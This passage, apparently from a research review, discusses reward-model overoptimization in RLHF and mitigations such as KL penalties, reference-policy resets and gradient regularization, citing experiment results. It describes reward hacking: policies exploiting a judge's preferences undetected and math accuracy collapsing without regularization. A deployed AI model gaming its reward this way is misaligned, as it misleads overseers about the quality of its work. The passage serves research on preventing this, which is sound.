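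In that experiment, the researchers reduced the gradient indirectly by periodically resetting the reference policy for the KL penalty to the current policy. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the resets gave a better curve of gold reward against KL than any fixed KL penalty they tried. They also raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, although a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy did not improve.

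They tested the explicit gradient penalty on AlpacaFarm but did not plot gold reward against KL. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2% of comparisons with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For two smaller policies, the gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was only 1.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a policy that exploited its preferences could go undetected.

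A test on grade-school mathematics avoids that problem because the answers can be checked. Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy against a small language model that judged its solutions. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

Gradient regularization can make up for some weakness in the reward model. In AlpacaFarm experiments with three reward models, its advantage was largest with the less accurate ones, while resetting the reference policy worked slightly better with the most accurate one. In the mathematics task, a policy trained with gradient regularization and a weaker judge matched one trained with a stronger judge and no regularization.

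Ackermann and colleagues' method is less likely to replace a better representation when the reward model's errors are broad and smooth. For example, a reward model that adds a little to the score for every extra sentence has no sharp peak for the method to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favour flat regions where the reward is wrong. Mistakes shared by a whole ensemble, such as a preference for long answers, could easily be broad and smooth too. A representation that separates length from quality would address the cause of that preference.

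For sharp errors, the two approaches may overlap. Paraphrase-consistency training, for example, already discourages large score differences between similar responses, so gradient regularization might add little. Researchers could test this by training policies against an ordinary reward model and one with a better representation, each with and without gradient regularization, and plotting gold reward against KL for all four combinations.
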